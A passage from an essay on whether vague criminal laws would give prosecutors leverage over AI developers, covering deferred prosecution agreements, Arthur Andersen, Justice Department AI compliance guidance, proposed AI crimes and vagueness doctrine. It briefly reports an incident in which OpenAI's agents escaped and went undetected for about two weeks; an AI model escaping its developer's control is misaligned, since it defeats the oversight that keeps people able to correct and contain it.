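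The example also shows two sources of leverage that critics of vague laws tend to treat as one. Most of the leverage comes from the harm an indictment does to a company, which would be just as great under a precise statute. Vagueness makes the threat of indictment believable. A company that has plainly obeyed a precise rule can dismiss a threat to charge it, since the prosecutor would have nothing to put in the indictment. Under a standard of reasonable care, the same company can't be sure it has complied, and a prosecutor may honestly think a jury would convict.

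### What prosecutors get in deferred prosecution agreements

Large companies often settle criminal cases through deferred prosecution agreements. The prosecutor files charges but suspends them, usually for two or three years, and drops them if the company meets the agreed conditions. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but the prosecutor files no charges. Judges have little say over either. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a trial judge could not reject a deferred prosecution agreement with Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, because he thought it too lenient.

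Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, attacked these agreements in *The Deferred Prosecution Racket*, a 2006 article in the Wall Street Journal. He argued that they make the prosecutor judge and jury as well, because the company gives up its chance to contest the charge and the prosecutor decides what it must do instead. In a chapter of *Prosecutors in the Boardroom* (2011), he drew on the constitutional doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Under this doctrine, even if the government can refuse someone a benefit, it may not be allowed to grant that benefit in return for something it could not demand directly. By this reasoning, prosecutors may decline to charge a company, but should not do so in return for control over how it runs its business.

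In *The Shadow Regulatory State* (2012), James Copland of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that prosecutors were using deferred prosecution agreements to change how whole companies operated, by making them replace executives, alter their sales practices or pay for outside monitors. A prosecutor needs only the company's signature to impose such changes, whereas a regulator would normally need authority from a statute and would have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court.

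Some agreements fit this description closely. In 2005 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, which prosecutors accused of misleading investors about its sales, agreed to endow a chair in business ethics at Seton Hall's law school. Chris Christie, the US attorney in the case, had graduated from the school. In 2008 the Justice Department placed restrictions on such payments to outside organisations.

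The case of KPMG, an accounting firm that faced indictment over tax shelters, was more serious. Under pressure from prosecutors, the firm limited the legal fees it paid for employees under investigation and stopped paying once they were indicted. KPMG got a deferred prosecution agreement, but its former employees had to pay for their own defense in an enormous trial. An appeals court ruled in 2008 that the government had violated their right to counsel, and upheld the dismissal of charges against thirteen of them. An engineer at an AI company could be in the same position, because her employer can protect itself by making her easier to prosecute.

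Anecdotes like these cannot show what is typical. For *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett systematically collected and examined 255 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2012. Most required the company to improve its compliance programme, its internal system for preventing and detecting crime. About a quarter required an independent monitor. Nearly half included no criminal fine, and prosecutors also charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases.

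Garrett's complaint is almost the opposite of Epstein's. He thinks prosecutors often ask for too little and seldom insist on evidence that the new compliance programmes work. He wants judges to supervise the agreements more closely and prosecutors to convict more companies.

His figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that prosecutors routinely extract as much as they can from companies. If the first invented example were typical, we would expect most agreements to include enormous payments, but a large share include no criminal fine. Big companies also have leverage, because they can afford years of litigation and prosecutors do not want to be blamed for thousands of lost jobs. The agreements can also serve a guilty company well, which is why defence lawyers ask for them.

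But Garrett's evidence does not refute the critics' point about who makes the rules. A compliance term that costs little can still have no basis in any statute. Vague terms also let the prosecutor judge whether the company has kept its promises, so the company faces the threat of revived charges for as long as the agreement lasts. In an AI case, prosecutors could demand outside testing before every release, or a monitor with access to unreleased models. A company anxious to avoid indictment might agree to both terms even though Congress has never required them.

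The Justice Department has recently tried to make settlements more predictable. In a May 2025 memorandum, it made prosecuting individuals its first priority and acknowledged that not all corporate misconduct warrants charging the company, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Companies that report themselves can now look up roughly what terms to expect. According to another law firm, Benesch, a company that discloses in good faith, cooperates and fixes the problem, but narrowly misses the requirements for the most lenient treatment, usually gets a non-prosecution agreement of at most three years, no monitor, and a 75% reduction from the low end of the sentencing guidelines.

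A published discount for companies that report themselves leaves less to negotiate, which should reduce the government's leverage. The discount helps least where the offence is vague, because a company has to decide whether to report itself before it knows whether it has committed a crime.

### Arthur Andersen and the companies that survived

Lawyers who think an indictment can destroy a company nearly always cite Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with about 28,000 employees in the United States. It audited Enron, the energy company whose fraud was exposed in 2001, and Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents as investigators closed in. Federal prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002 for persuading employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. A jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped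 auditing public companies.

The judge fined Andersen only $500,000. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction because the jury instructions had been too loose. The statute covered people who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded others to withhold documents, but the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful.

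Andersen is therefore a real case of an indictment doing huge damage to a firm even though the fine was small and the charge failed on appeal. It is less clear how much of the damage came from the indictment, because clients had been leaving since Enron collapsed and companies have little reason to hire an auditor whose signature nobody trusts. Andersen also depended on permission to practise before the Securities and Exchange Commission, which a convicted auditor would lose.

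Gabriel Markoff tested the broader claim in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) by tracing what happened to publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010. He found none that failed because of its conviction. On this evidence, Andersen was an exception, and prosecutors who settle for fear of destroying a company usually overestimate that risk.

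Markoff's study is a strong reply to the claim that conviction normally destroys a company, but it does not show that indictment does little damage. Prosecutors may have avoided charging the companies most likely to collapse, which would leave a sample made up mostly of companies that could survive conviction. Most convicted companies also plead guilty, often after arranging with regulators to keep their licences and contracts, which is much less disruptive than fighting an indictment. The study makes ruinous indictments look rare, but a company can survive and still lose a great deal of money. It does not establish whether the usual loss is nearer to $100 million or $3 billion.

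Frontier developers probably differ a good deal in how much a prosecution could hurt them. Google has a large advertising business to fall back on, and its customers would keep using its search engine during a trial. A company that sells only AI and needs new investment every year is more vulnerable, especially if it works for the government. The same offence would therefore give prosecutors far more power over some developers than over others, even if they treated every case alike. Executives' beliefs also matter, because a board that fears Andersen's fate will settle on bad terms even if Markoff is right.

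### The Justice Department's guidance for AI companies

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5, 2026, could already use this kind of leverage on AI companies, although it has no special AI crime to enforce. Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws in late September, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). The task force's name follows a presidential order that tells federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, without changing its legal definition.

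The US Justice Department's AI task force is meant to pursue foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. It will also write rules for prosecuting AI crimes and absorb the unit the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court, as Stanciuc reported in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (2026). The same office will therefore prosecute AI companies and fight state regulation of AI. A developer that has lobbied for a state law might wonder whether prosecutors will hold that against it, though nothing in the announcement suggests they will.

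One statement in the announcement went beyond fraud and misuse. Stephen Weiss, who leads the task force with Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, said the department had a responsibility to use law enforcement tools to "ensure companies exercise vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended" (J News Network, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). No general federal law requires AI developers to have such controls. If prosecutors got companies to adopt them by threatening other charges, they would be doing exactly what Copland objected to.

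The department explained its approach more carefully on December 3, when Blanche issued a nine-page memorandum on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It supplements existing guidance, which has included questions about AI since 2024. Prosecutors consult this guidance when deciding whether to charge a company and what to demand in a settlement, so a poor evaluation can be expensive even without a trial.

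According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, and Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, prosecutors will want to know:

- what the company allowed its AI to do, and who was responsible for overseeing it
- whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks of the work handed to the system
- which tools the company uses to track and reduce risks
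- how managers learn about incidents and respond to them
- whether senior leaders appear to understand the risks
- whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people decided and what the system did
- whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across different systems, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began

The question about records applies, for example, to some businesses that choose "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers, with some exceptions. Prosecutors are to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the business kept other evidence.

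There is a good case that the memorandum gives useful notice. The department stated that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment, and that the guidance created no new legal obligations. Using AI does not change the elements of any crime, and a system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself make anyone guilty. Weak controls do not usually prove a guilty mind either. A company can get credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, particularly if the programme detected the problem in time for the company to fix and report it.

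These assurances matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the models did something their developer had not intended. Under the guidance, the escape alone would not justify a charge against OpenAI. Prosecutors would look at what staff had authorised, what warnings they had received and how they had responded. Prosecutors were always likely to ask questions like these, and a company is better off seeing them before an investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) also quoted Woodward as saying that the guidance should "provide predictability".

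A less friendly reading is that the prosecutors' questions amount to safety rules for the AI industry. A company that fears indictment will treat "was this reasonable?" as an instruction to do whatever the prosecutor would find reasonable. It may, for example, abandon zero data retention, which it chose to protect its customers' privacy. Weiss came close to listing duties when he urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". The memorandum also describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, as informative, so a company's commitments under it could influence how a prosecutor judges its controls.

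Nobody voted on any of this, and the task force can revise it at any time. A company can't hold prosecutors to it either, because the department's internal policies generally give defendants no rights they can enforce in court. The assurance about unexpected behaviour therefore depends on the officials who gave it keeping their word. Priorities can change just as easily. Under another recent memorandum, prosecutors "must place great weight" on certain factors in corporate fraud cases, including threats to national security, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*.

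On balance, the first reading describes the present situation better. The guidance applies only when prosecutors already suspect a crime, and the crimes they can charge, such as fraud, lying to the government and hacking, mostly require intent or knowledge. A developer that has told the truth and hacked nothing gives prosecutors little basis for a case, even if its record-keeping is mediocre.

That protection exists because the underlying crimes are narrow, and Congress could remove it. The memorandum notes an exception for laws such as the Bank Secrecy Act, under which poor controls can be part of the offence. Banks must maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and willfully failing to do so is a crime. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to commit that crime, among others, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in total to the Justice Department and regulators. The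 questions in Blanche's memorandum now help prosecutors decide how leniently to treat a company. If Congress made it a crime to develop AI without reasonable controls, the answers would also largely determine whether the company had committed a crime.

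## The case for broad criminal standards

Supporters of broad criminal laws reply that precise laws have a drawback too, because people can study them to find harmful acts they don't cover. Samuel Buell, a Duke law professor who earlier helped prosecute Arthur Andersen, has developed this argument more fully than anyone else. He writes mainly about fraud, but much of what he says about financiers could apply to AI developers.

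### Why exact rules leave gaps

Buell (2008), in *The Upside of Overbreadth*, agrees with the critics that many federal crimes cover too much conduct, but doubts that legislators can always fix this by narrowing them. Sometimes a law cannot reach conduct that deserves punishment without also covering conduct that does not. The problem is worst when offenders have the money to keep adapting their conduct to stay outside the law. Lawmakers respond by widening the law, and offenders look for the next gap. In these areas, Buell would accept broad definitions and protect innocent people by relying more on proof of a guilty mind, redesigning enforcement institutions and changing how courts sentence.

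In *Novel Criminal Fraud*, Buell (2006) imagines a chief executive whose company lends her up to $5 million at a time and lets her repay the loan in company stock. The company's lawyers have found no securities rule that forbids this or requires her to report it. When the share price starts to fall, she borrows $5 million and repays it in stock twenty times in six months, turning $100 million of falling stock into cash without telling the directors or shareholders. The company then goes bankrupt. A rule specific enough to forbid this scheme would have had to describe it in advance, and she would then probably have chosen a different one.

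If courts limited fraud to schemes that the law has already condemned, or let defendants plead that they did not know a scheme was criminal, the first person to try each new scheme would go free. But if prosecutors could call anything fraud once it had caused enough outrage, nobody would have fair warning, and Buell accepts that prosecutors might then act on whim or prejudice.

His solution is to ask whether the defendant knew at the time that others would consider the conduct wrong. Courts call this "consciousness of wrongdoing" and usually infer it from attempts to hide something, as English judges were already doing in 1601. If the chief executive had told the bookkeepers not to discuss her stock transactions with anyone, most people would conclude that she knew she was cheating. In 2002 a federal appeals panel reasoned this way about injury lawyers who had bribed insurance adjusters to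 speed up their clients' claims. The lawyers said they could not have known from the fraud statute that this was a crime, but the panel pointed out that they had kept the bribes out of their financial records.

Some of the best-known critics of broad crimes accept part of this argument. Buell quotes John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, who warned in 1983 that if courts froze the mail fraud statute, "new forms of predatory behavior" would appear too quickly for legislatures to respond. Stuntz also thought that a narrow fraud statute would miss subtle but seriously dishonest schemes.

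Other critics object to how prosecutors have used the flexibility. The law firm Duane Morris complains that prosecutors keep offering novel fraud theories despite the Supreme Court's repeated efforts to confine the statutes to property. After the Court limited one fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), Buell told a Senate committee that the decision was somewhat arbitrary and risked leaving important forms of abusive deception outside federal criminal law. He may be right about the gap, but by the time the Court rejected a fraud theory, the defendants had already been indicted and tried on it.

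### An open-ended standard for AI

AI developers have the money and skill to find gaps in a technical rule, and they know far more than any legislature about what they are building. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a criminal statute required outside testing above the same threshold, a developer could avoid the requirement by training a model slightly below it, then letting the model use much more computing power when it answers questions, which the threshold does not count.

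A technical rule can also become outdated without anyone trying to evade it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. If the legislature had listed dangerous capabilities in the Act, the list would describe an earlier generation of models by the time anyone could enforce it.

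An offence of recklessly releasing or connecting a dangerous system would avoid both problems, because it would not depend on a list or a threshold. It is less clear whether Buell's method of sorting the guilty from the innocent would work for such an offence. Fraud involves deception, so trying to hide the facts is often part of the wrong itself. But a developer can release a dangerous model openly, and it may keep test results secret for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or not publishing instructions for a cyberattack. Buell admits that people conceal things for innocent reasons even in ordinary business, and these reasons are especially common in AI.

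If executives hid a failed containment test from their board, or told engineers to delete messages about it, a jury could still reasonably infer that they expected others to condemn the release.

A prosecutor would not need anything like this to prove recklessness. The heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, and a prosecutor could quote those statements against almost any release. A careful judge would insist on evidence about the particular model, but the case might then depend on whether the risk was justifiable, which developers dispute. Buell (2015) argues in *Culpability and Modern Crime* that in borderline cases of crimes such as fraud and bribery, punishment is justified only if the defendant went ahead despite some notice that the conduct was wrongful. By that reasoning, an AI offence would require more than ordinary recklessness.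 Prosecutors might have to show, for example, that the developer ignored a warning from its own safety staff or failed to take a precaution it had publicly promised.

### What a guilty-mind requirement does before trial

Critics' more serious objection is that requiring proof of a guilty mind protects a defendant at trial, but most large companies settle before one. The invented company from the previous section would lose $3 billion from an indictment alone. If a stricter mental-state requirement cut its chance of conviction from 10% to 5%, the most it would rationally pay to avoid indictment would fall only from $3.05 billion to $3.025 billion.

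But a stricter guilty-mind requirement might also make the prosecutor less willing to indict. If it cut the chance of indictment from 20% to 5%, the limit would fall from $610 million to about $151 million. The requirement can therefore help a company that settles, but mostly by making the threat of indictment less believable.

How believable a criminal charge is depends on the evidence. A company can easily show that it obeyed a written order, but recklessness is much harder to disprove before trial, because engineers who debate safety as part of their job will have written many alarming messages.

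Buell's own safeguard, consciousness of wrongdoing, is also informal. He points out that nothing in current law, except perhaps the constitutional guarantee of due process, makes prosecutors or judges look for it. He hesitates to write it into statutes because juries might apply it unevenly and offenders might learn which signs of guilt to avoid leaving. Like Jackson, he places a good deal of trust in the prosecutor, and when a company settles before charges, there may be no judge to correct a mistake. His proposal to redesign enforcement institutions suggests that he does not think mental-state rules are enough. Critics who fear prosecutors' leverage could accept much of his account of evasion and still say that those institutions need to change first.

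### The shortage of corporate prosecutions

Many scholars think the main problem with corporate crime is that prosecutors bring too few cases. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, made this argument about industrial disasters in *Why Not Jail?* (2014). Her examples include the 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 miners, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers the same month. She thought regulators had become too weak and underfunded to prevent such disasters, so prosecutors had to step in. Her argument applies naturally to AI, which has no dedicated federal regulator.

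Coffee came to a similar view in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2020), although he had spent years warning that criminal law was spreading into matters better left to civil courts. Investigating a large company takes more people than prosecutors have, so they rely on law firms that the company hires. Those firms have little incentive to build a case against the executives who chose them. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, asked in a 2014 essay why prosecutors had charged no senior executives over the 2008 financial crisis, when they had convicted more than 800 people after the savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s. He took no position on whether particular bankers were guilty, but he rejected the excuse that intent was too hard to prove, since prosecutors could have argued willful blindness.

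The latest federal figures generally support the claim that enforcement is declining:

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar cases | 2,008 in the six months to March 2026 | On course for half the annual level of 20 years earlier |
| New white-collar prosecutions | 428 in June 2026 | Down 18% on a year earlier |
| Prosecuted financial fraud cases | 51 in 2025 | Ten-year average of 73 |

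The first figure comes from The Economist's *There’s never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026), which used data from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University. The June total is from TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026), and the count of financial fraud cases is from Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime* (2026). The number of convicted companies fell even more steeply over a longer period. According to the US Sentencing Commission, federal courts sentenced about 300 organisations in 2000 and 90 in 2021.

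The Justice Department (2026) describes 2025 as a "record-setting" year for its Fraud Section, the specialist unit in Washington, but Reuters' *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section year in review* (2026) describes activity as largely in line with 2024. Both accounts are compatible with the falling totals, because the section brings only some of the country's white-collar cases and the decline seems to be happening elsewhere. *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reported that tax fraud investigations fell by 63% in 2025 as the administration moved federal agents to immigration work.

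These figures don't show how much corporate crime goes unpunished, since nobody knows how much there is. They also do little to support broader laws, because Coffee and Rakoff mostly describe prosecutors who lack staff or determination, which a new statute would not supply. A department that brings half as many cases under broader laws has even more freedom to choose its defendants, which is what critics of leverage fear. Some already accuse the current administration of dropping cases against firms it favours.

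AI is a partial exception, because in a case like the Hugging Face breach prosecutors may lack an applicable offence as well as staff. That is a good reason to fill that gap in the law, but a much weaker one for adopting a general criminal standard for unsafe development.

### Reckless homicide and equal treatment

Ordinary people already live under broad criminal standards. A driver who kills someone while racing through a residential street can go to prison for reckless homicide or manslaughter, although no statute lists every way to drive recklessly. The Model Penal Code also makes it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Supporters of broad standards argue that if a truck driver has to judge which risks are unjustifiable, a company with hundreds of lawyers should not get an exact list of them.

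Companies can sometimes be prosecuted under these laws. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in a fire in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank critics considered dangerous. In 2020 PG&E, a California utility, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. Prosecutors could in principle bring similar charges if an AI company's recklessness killed someone. Supporters of a new AI offence therefore need to explain what it would add. Their best examples are serious harms that do not kill or injure anyone, such as cyberattacks.

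The comparison with homicide is also imperfect. Reckless homicide has a vague standard of conduct, but its required result is clear, since the defendant must have caused a death. An offence of releasing an unsafe model might require no harm at all. Reckless endangerment is a closer comparison, but the Code treats it as a misdemeanour, and jurors know much more about driving than about testing AI models.

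Critics such as Luna can also answer that broad crimes are unfair to truck drivers, so legislatures should narrow the law for everyone. That position is consistent, but legislatures have shown little interest in it. If they narrow the law only for companies, they will help the defendants who need help least. Levin's warning about progressives who make exceptions for defendants they dislike applies equally to conservatives who make exceptions for business.

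The argument from equality also weakens the objection about settlements. The great majority of people convicted in federal court plead guilty, often because a trial could bring a much longer sentence, and many await the outcome in jail. An AI company that fears losing contracts is under pressure too, but it can pay for years of litigation and negotiate for a deferred prosecution agreement, which few people charged with drug offences get. Anyone who rejects a broad AI crime because it would give prosecutors leverage over companies should be at least as worried about the leverage prosecutors have over poorer defendants.

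### Elected prosecutors

Another argument for broad standards is democratic accountability. A legislature cannot foresee every dangerous use of AI, so it defines the offense in general terms and lets a prosecutor whom voters can remove decide when it applies. Voters in more than forty states elect their local prosecutors, and most states also elect an attorney general. A company may have more influence over a technical rule, which its lobbyists can help draft, than over an elected official enforcing a broad statute.

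New York has tested something like this with the Martin Act, its securities fraud law. Izant notes in *Mens Rea and the Martin Act* that the scarcity of federal prosecutions after the 2008 crisis could give the state's attorney general a larger role, because the Act is widely thought to require less proof of guilt than federal law. The consensus is that its misdemeanour offence carries strict liability. In 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general, used the Act to investigate Merrill Lynch, whose analysts had recommended stocks to the public while disparaging them in private emails. Merrill agreed to pay $100 million and change how its analysts worked. The case never went to trial, and voters elected Spitzer governor in 2006.

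Supporters can fairly say that Spitzer exposed real misconduct that federal officials had missed. Critics can reply that he, a single state official, reformed a national industry by threatening to use an exceptionally broad statute, and that this made him more popular.

Elections are a weak check on prosecutors. Ronald Wright found in *How Prosecutor Elections Fail Us* (2009) that incumbents seeking re-election won about 95% of the time and usually had no opponent. Even a competitive election does little to protect an unpopular defendant, because voters may want the prosecutor to bring charges. An AI company that most people distrust would be an attractive target for a candidate who needed publicity. One county's voters would also be choosing a prosecutor whose cases could affect a product used nationwide.

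*A Troubling Collision* uses the indictment of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, to argue that broad coercion statutes are dangerous when state prosecutors are unchecked. A grand jury charged him in 2014 for threatening to veto funding for an anti-corruption unit unless the local district attorney, who had pleaded guilty to drunk driving, resigned. The state's highest criminal court ended the case in 2016. The case is an imperfect example of elected prosecutors going too far, because a special prosecutor appointed by a judge handled it.

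The democratic argument is even weaker for federal crimes. The president appoints the US attorneys, so voters can hold them to account only through the president, which does little to reassure a company that fears the president's hostility.

### Who wants crimes for AI developers

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, was an early supporter of criminal penalties. Its model bill of April 2024 would have required permits for advanced AI and monitoring of the hardware used to build it, and would have given officials emergency powers (*Model Legislation*, 2024). The group's communications director said the bill would "impose civil and criminal liability on developers" (FXStreet, *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers*). The group argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the government needed to prepare for one.

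A critic in Reason objected that the bill would regulate harmless systems. The Center for AI Policy replied in its *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempted tools such as weather forecasting models. Congress did not take up the proposal. The group's next model bill, in 2025, focused on safety testing.

Politicians of both parties have made more recent proposals. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would impose criminal fines of up to $100,000 on companies that offer chatbots while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbots risk drawing minors into sexual conduct or encouraging suicide. The Act follows the pattern Buell defends, describing the danger in general terms and relying on the mental-state requirement to exclude innocent developers. Florida's attorney general wants criminal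 penalties for companies whose AI products people use to facilitate crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

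In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors justify their bill by saying that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped, and that the leaders of OpenAI and its rivals admit they do not fully understand the technology. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous to handle safely, but the sponsors say none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour the promise. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors compare the proposed prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

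If their assessment of the danger is right, waiting for a disaster before prosecuting anyone would be foolish, and a severe penalty for building the system would make sense. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful for drafting the law. The main federal nuclear weapons crimes require the defendant to act knowingly or willfully, and physicists can say what a nuclear weapon is. The sponsors' bill also covers reckless violations, Reason reports, and it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do this, so the leading developers might be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect.

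A prosecutor could not realistically charge everyone who had built, funded or possessed such a system, and would have to choose among them. A guilty-mind requirement would not narrow the choice much, because developers know what their models can do and often advertise it. Supporters could reply that the bill is meant to stop the leading developers. Congress could then name the activity it wants to stop, which would give prosecutors less discretion.

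Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones, and hoped that some Republicans might vote for it. The existing bill uses that term once without defining it, so the new bill's sponsors would still have to decide how much help from AI turns ordinary research into a crime.

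## Whether AI safety standards are too vague for criminal law

If Congress bans recursive self-improvement without defining it, a defendant can ask a court to throw out the charge, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people under a law that is too vague. Courts would probably uphold most broad AI offences, though critics often suggest otherwise, since American criminal law has long contained words like "reasonable" and "substantial". But an offence can be clear enough to satisfy the Constitution and still leave an AI developer unable to tell whether it is breaking the law.

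### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Between March 1975 and January 1977, California police detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times. They relied on a state law that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to identify themselves and account for their presence when an officer asked. Prosecutors charged Lawson twice and won one conviction, and he sued.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) is a standard authority for the two tests of vagueness. Ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law prohibits, and the law must not encourage arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement. The justices thought the second test more important and wanted legislatures to give police, prosecutors and juries at least minimal guidelines.

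California's courts had read the law as requiring "credible and reliable" identification, meaning identification with "reasonable assurance" that it was authentic. The state's lawyers conceded that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was satisfied with the identification. A jogger without papers might satisfy one officer by giving his name and address, while another officer might question him about his route. The Court struck the law down by seven votes to two.

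The second test addresses much the same fear as the objection about leverage. A developer is in Lawson's position if it can find out whether its model is "safe" only by waiting to see whether a prosecutor is satisfied. But the Court noted that due process does not require "impossible standards" of clarity, and it saw no reason why California could not have been more precise. Legislators writing about frontier AI have a better excuse for imprecision than California had.

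Courts give businesses less protection from vague laws than they give pedestrians. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance that required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Violators faced fines of $10 to $500 a day. Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and clips, argued that it could not tell which items counted. The Court reasoned that economic regulation usually has a narrow subject, and that a business can read the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean. It also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties and in laws that require a guilty mind. Proposals that leave the mental state unspecified, as Florida's attorney general has done, lose the extra tolerance given to laws that require a guilty mind.

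Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls these distinctions "blunt categorizations", and they conflict when applied to an AI safety offence. Judges should review the offence strictly because it is a crime, but leniently because it regulates sophisticated companies and requires recklessness. *Hoffman Estates* contains no formula for combining these factors. The decision also relies on businesses being able to ask an official what a rule requires, which works badly for frontier AI because no official can yet tell a developer how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

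### Crimes that depend on a matter of degree

Prosecutors who wanted a broad AI standard would rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nash v. United States* (1913). The defendants ran the American Naval Stores Company, which traded turpentine and rosin. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to restrain and monopolise trade by methods such as selling far below cost to ruin competitors, spreading false reports about stocks, and trying to bribe rivals' employees. Two years earlier, the Court had read the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, to forbid only unreasonable restraints of trade. The defendants objected that a man could therefore go to prison because a jury of "less competent men" disagreed with his honest estimate of what was reasonable. An AI executive could make the same objection to a broad safety standard.

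Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the vagueness objection in *Nash v. United States*. He pointed out that a defendant's fate often depends on "estimating rightly" how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. In homicide, for example, the same fatal act may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous common experience shows it to be. The defendants still won their appeal because the trial judge had given the jury a faulty instruction.

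Holmes's example is less helpful for AI, because jurors have no common experience of releasing a frontier model. Expert witnesses can partly make up for this, as they could in a case about turpentine. But experts on AI disagree about the danger itself, so a jury would often have to choose between them.

In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), however, the Court struck down a wartime law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. A common explanation for the different result is that centuries of court decisions on restraint of trade had given the Sherman Act's words a meaning that "unreasonable price" lacked. Courts interpreting an AI offence could draw on the civil law of negligence, but they would have almost no decisions about AI models to guide them.

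Criminal antitrust law also became narrower in practice. In 1978 the Court required proof of intent in criminal Sherman Act cases, partly because illegal conduct can be hard to distinguish from legitimate competition. Although *Nash* is still good law, prosecutors now mostly reserve criminal charges for clear violations such as price-fixing and leave harder questions of reasonableness to civil lawsuits.

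The most useful modern precedent for AI is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal statute imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on people who possessed a gun illegally after three convictions for violent felonies. It counted as violent any felony that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had actually done, imagine an ordinary instance of the crime, and decide whether that was risky enough. After several failed attempts to make sense of this clause, the Supreme Court struck it down as too vague. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

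A crime of recklessly releasing a dangerous model would probably survive a vagueness challenge under *Johnson*, since the jury would consider a particular model, its test results and what the executives knew. Defence lawyers could reply that if no catastrophe has happened, the jury must still imagine how one might, but the same is true in reckless driving cases where nobody gets hurt.

### How courts narrow a vague statute

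Judges usually try to save a vague statute by reading it narrowly. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, argued that the federal crime of depriving others of "the intangible right of honest services" was too vague. Congress had enacted those words in 1988 to restore a wider reading of mail fraud. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed that a broad reading would raise serious constitutional doubts. It found that most of the older decisions Congress had wanted to restore involved bribes or kickbacks, and it limited the crime to bribes and kickbacks. Scalia, who accused the majority of doing a legislature's job by inventing a new crime, would have held the statute too vague, as would two other justices.

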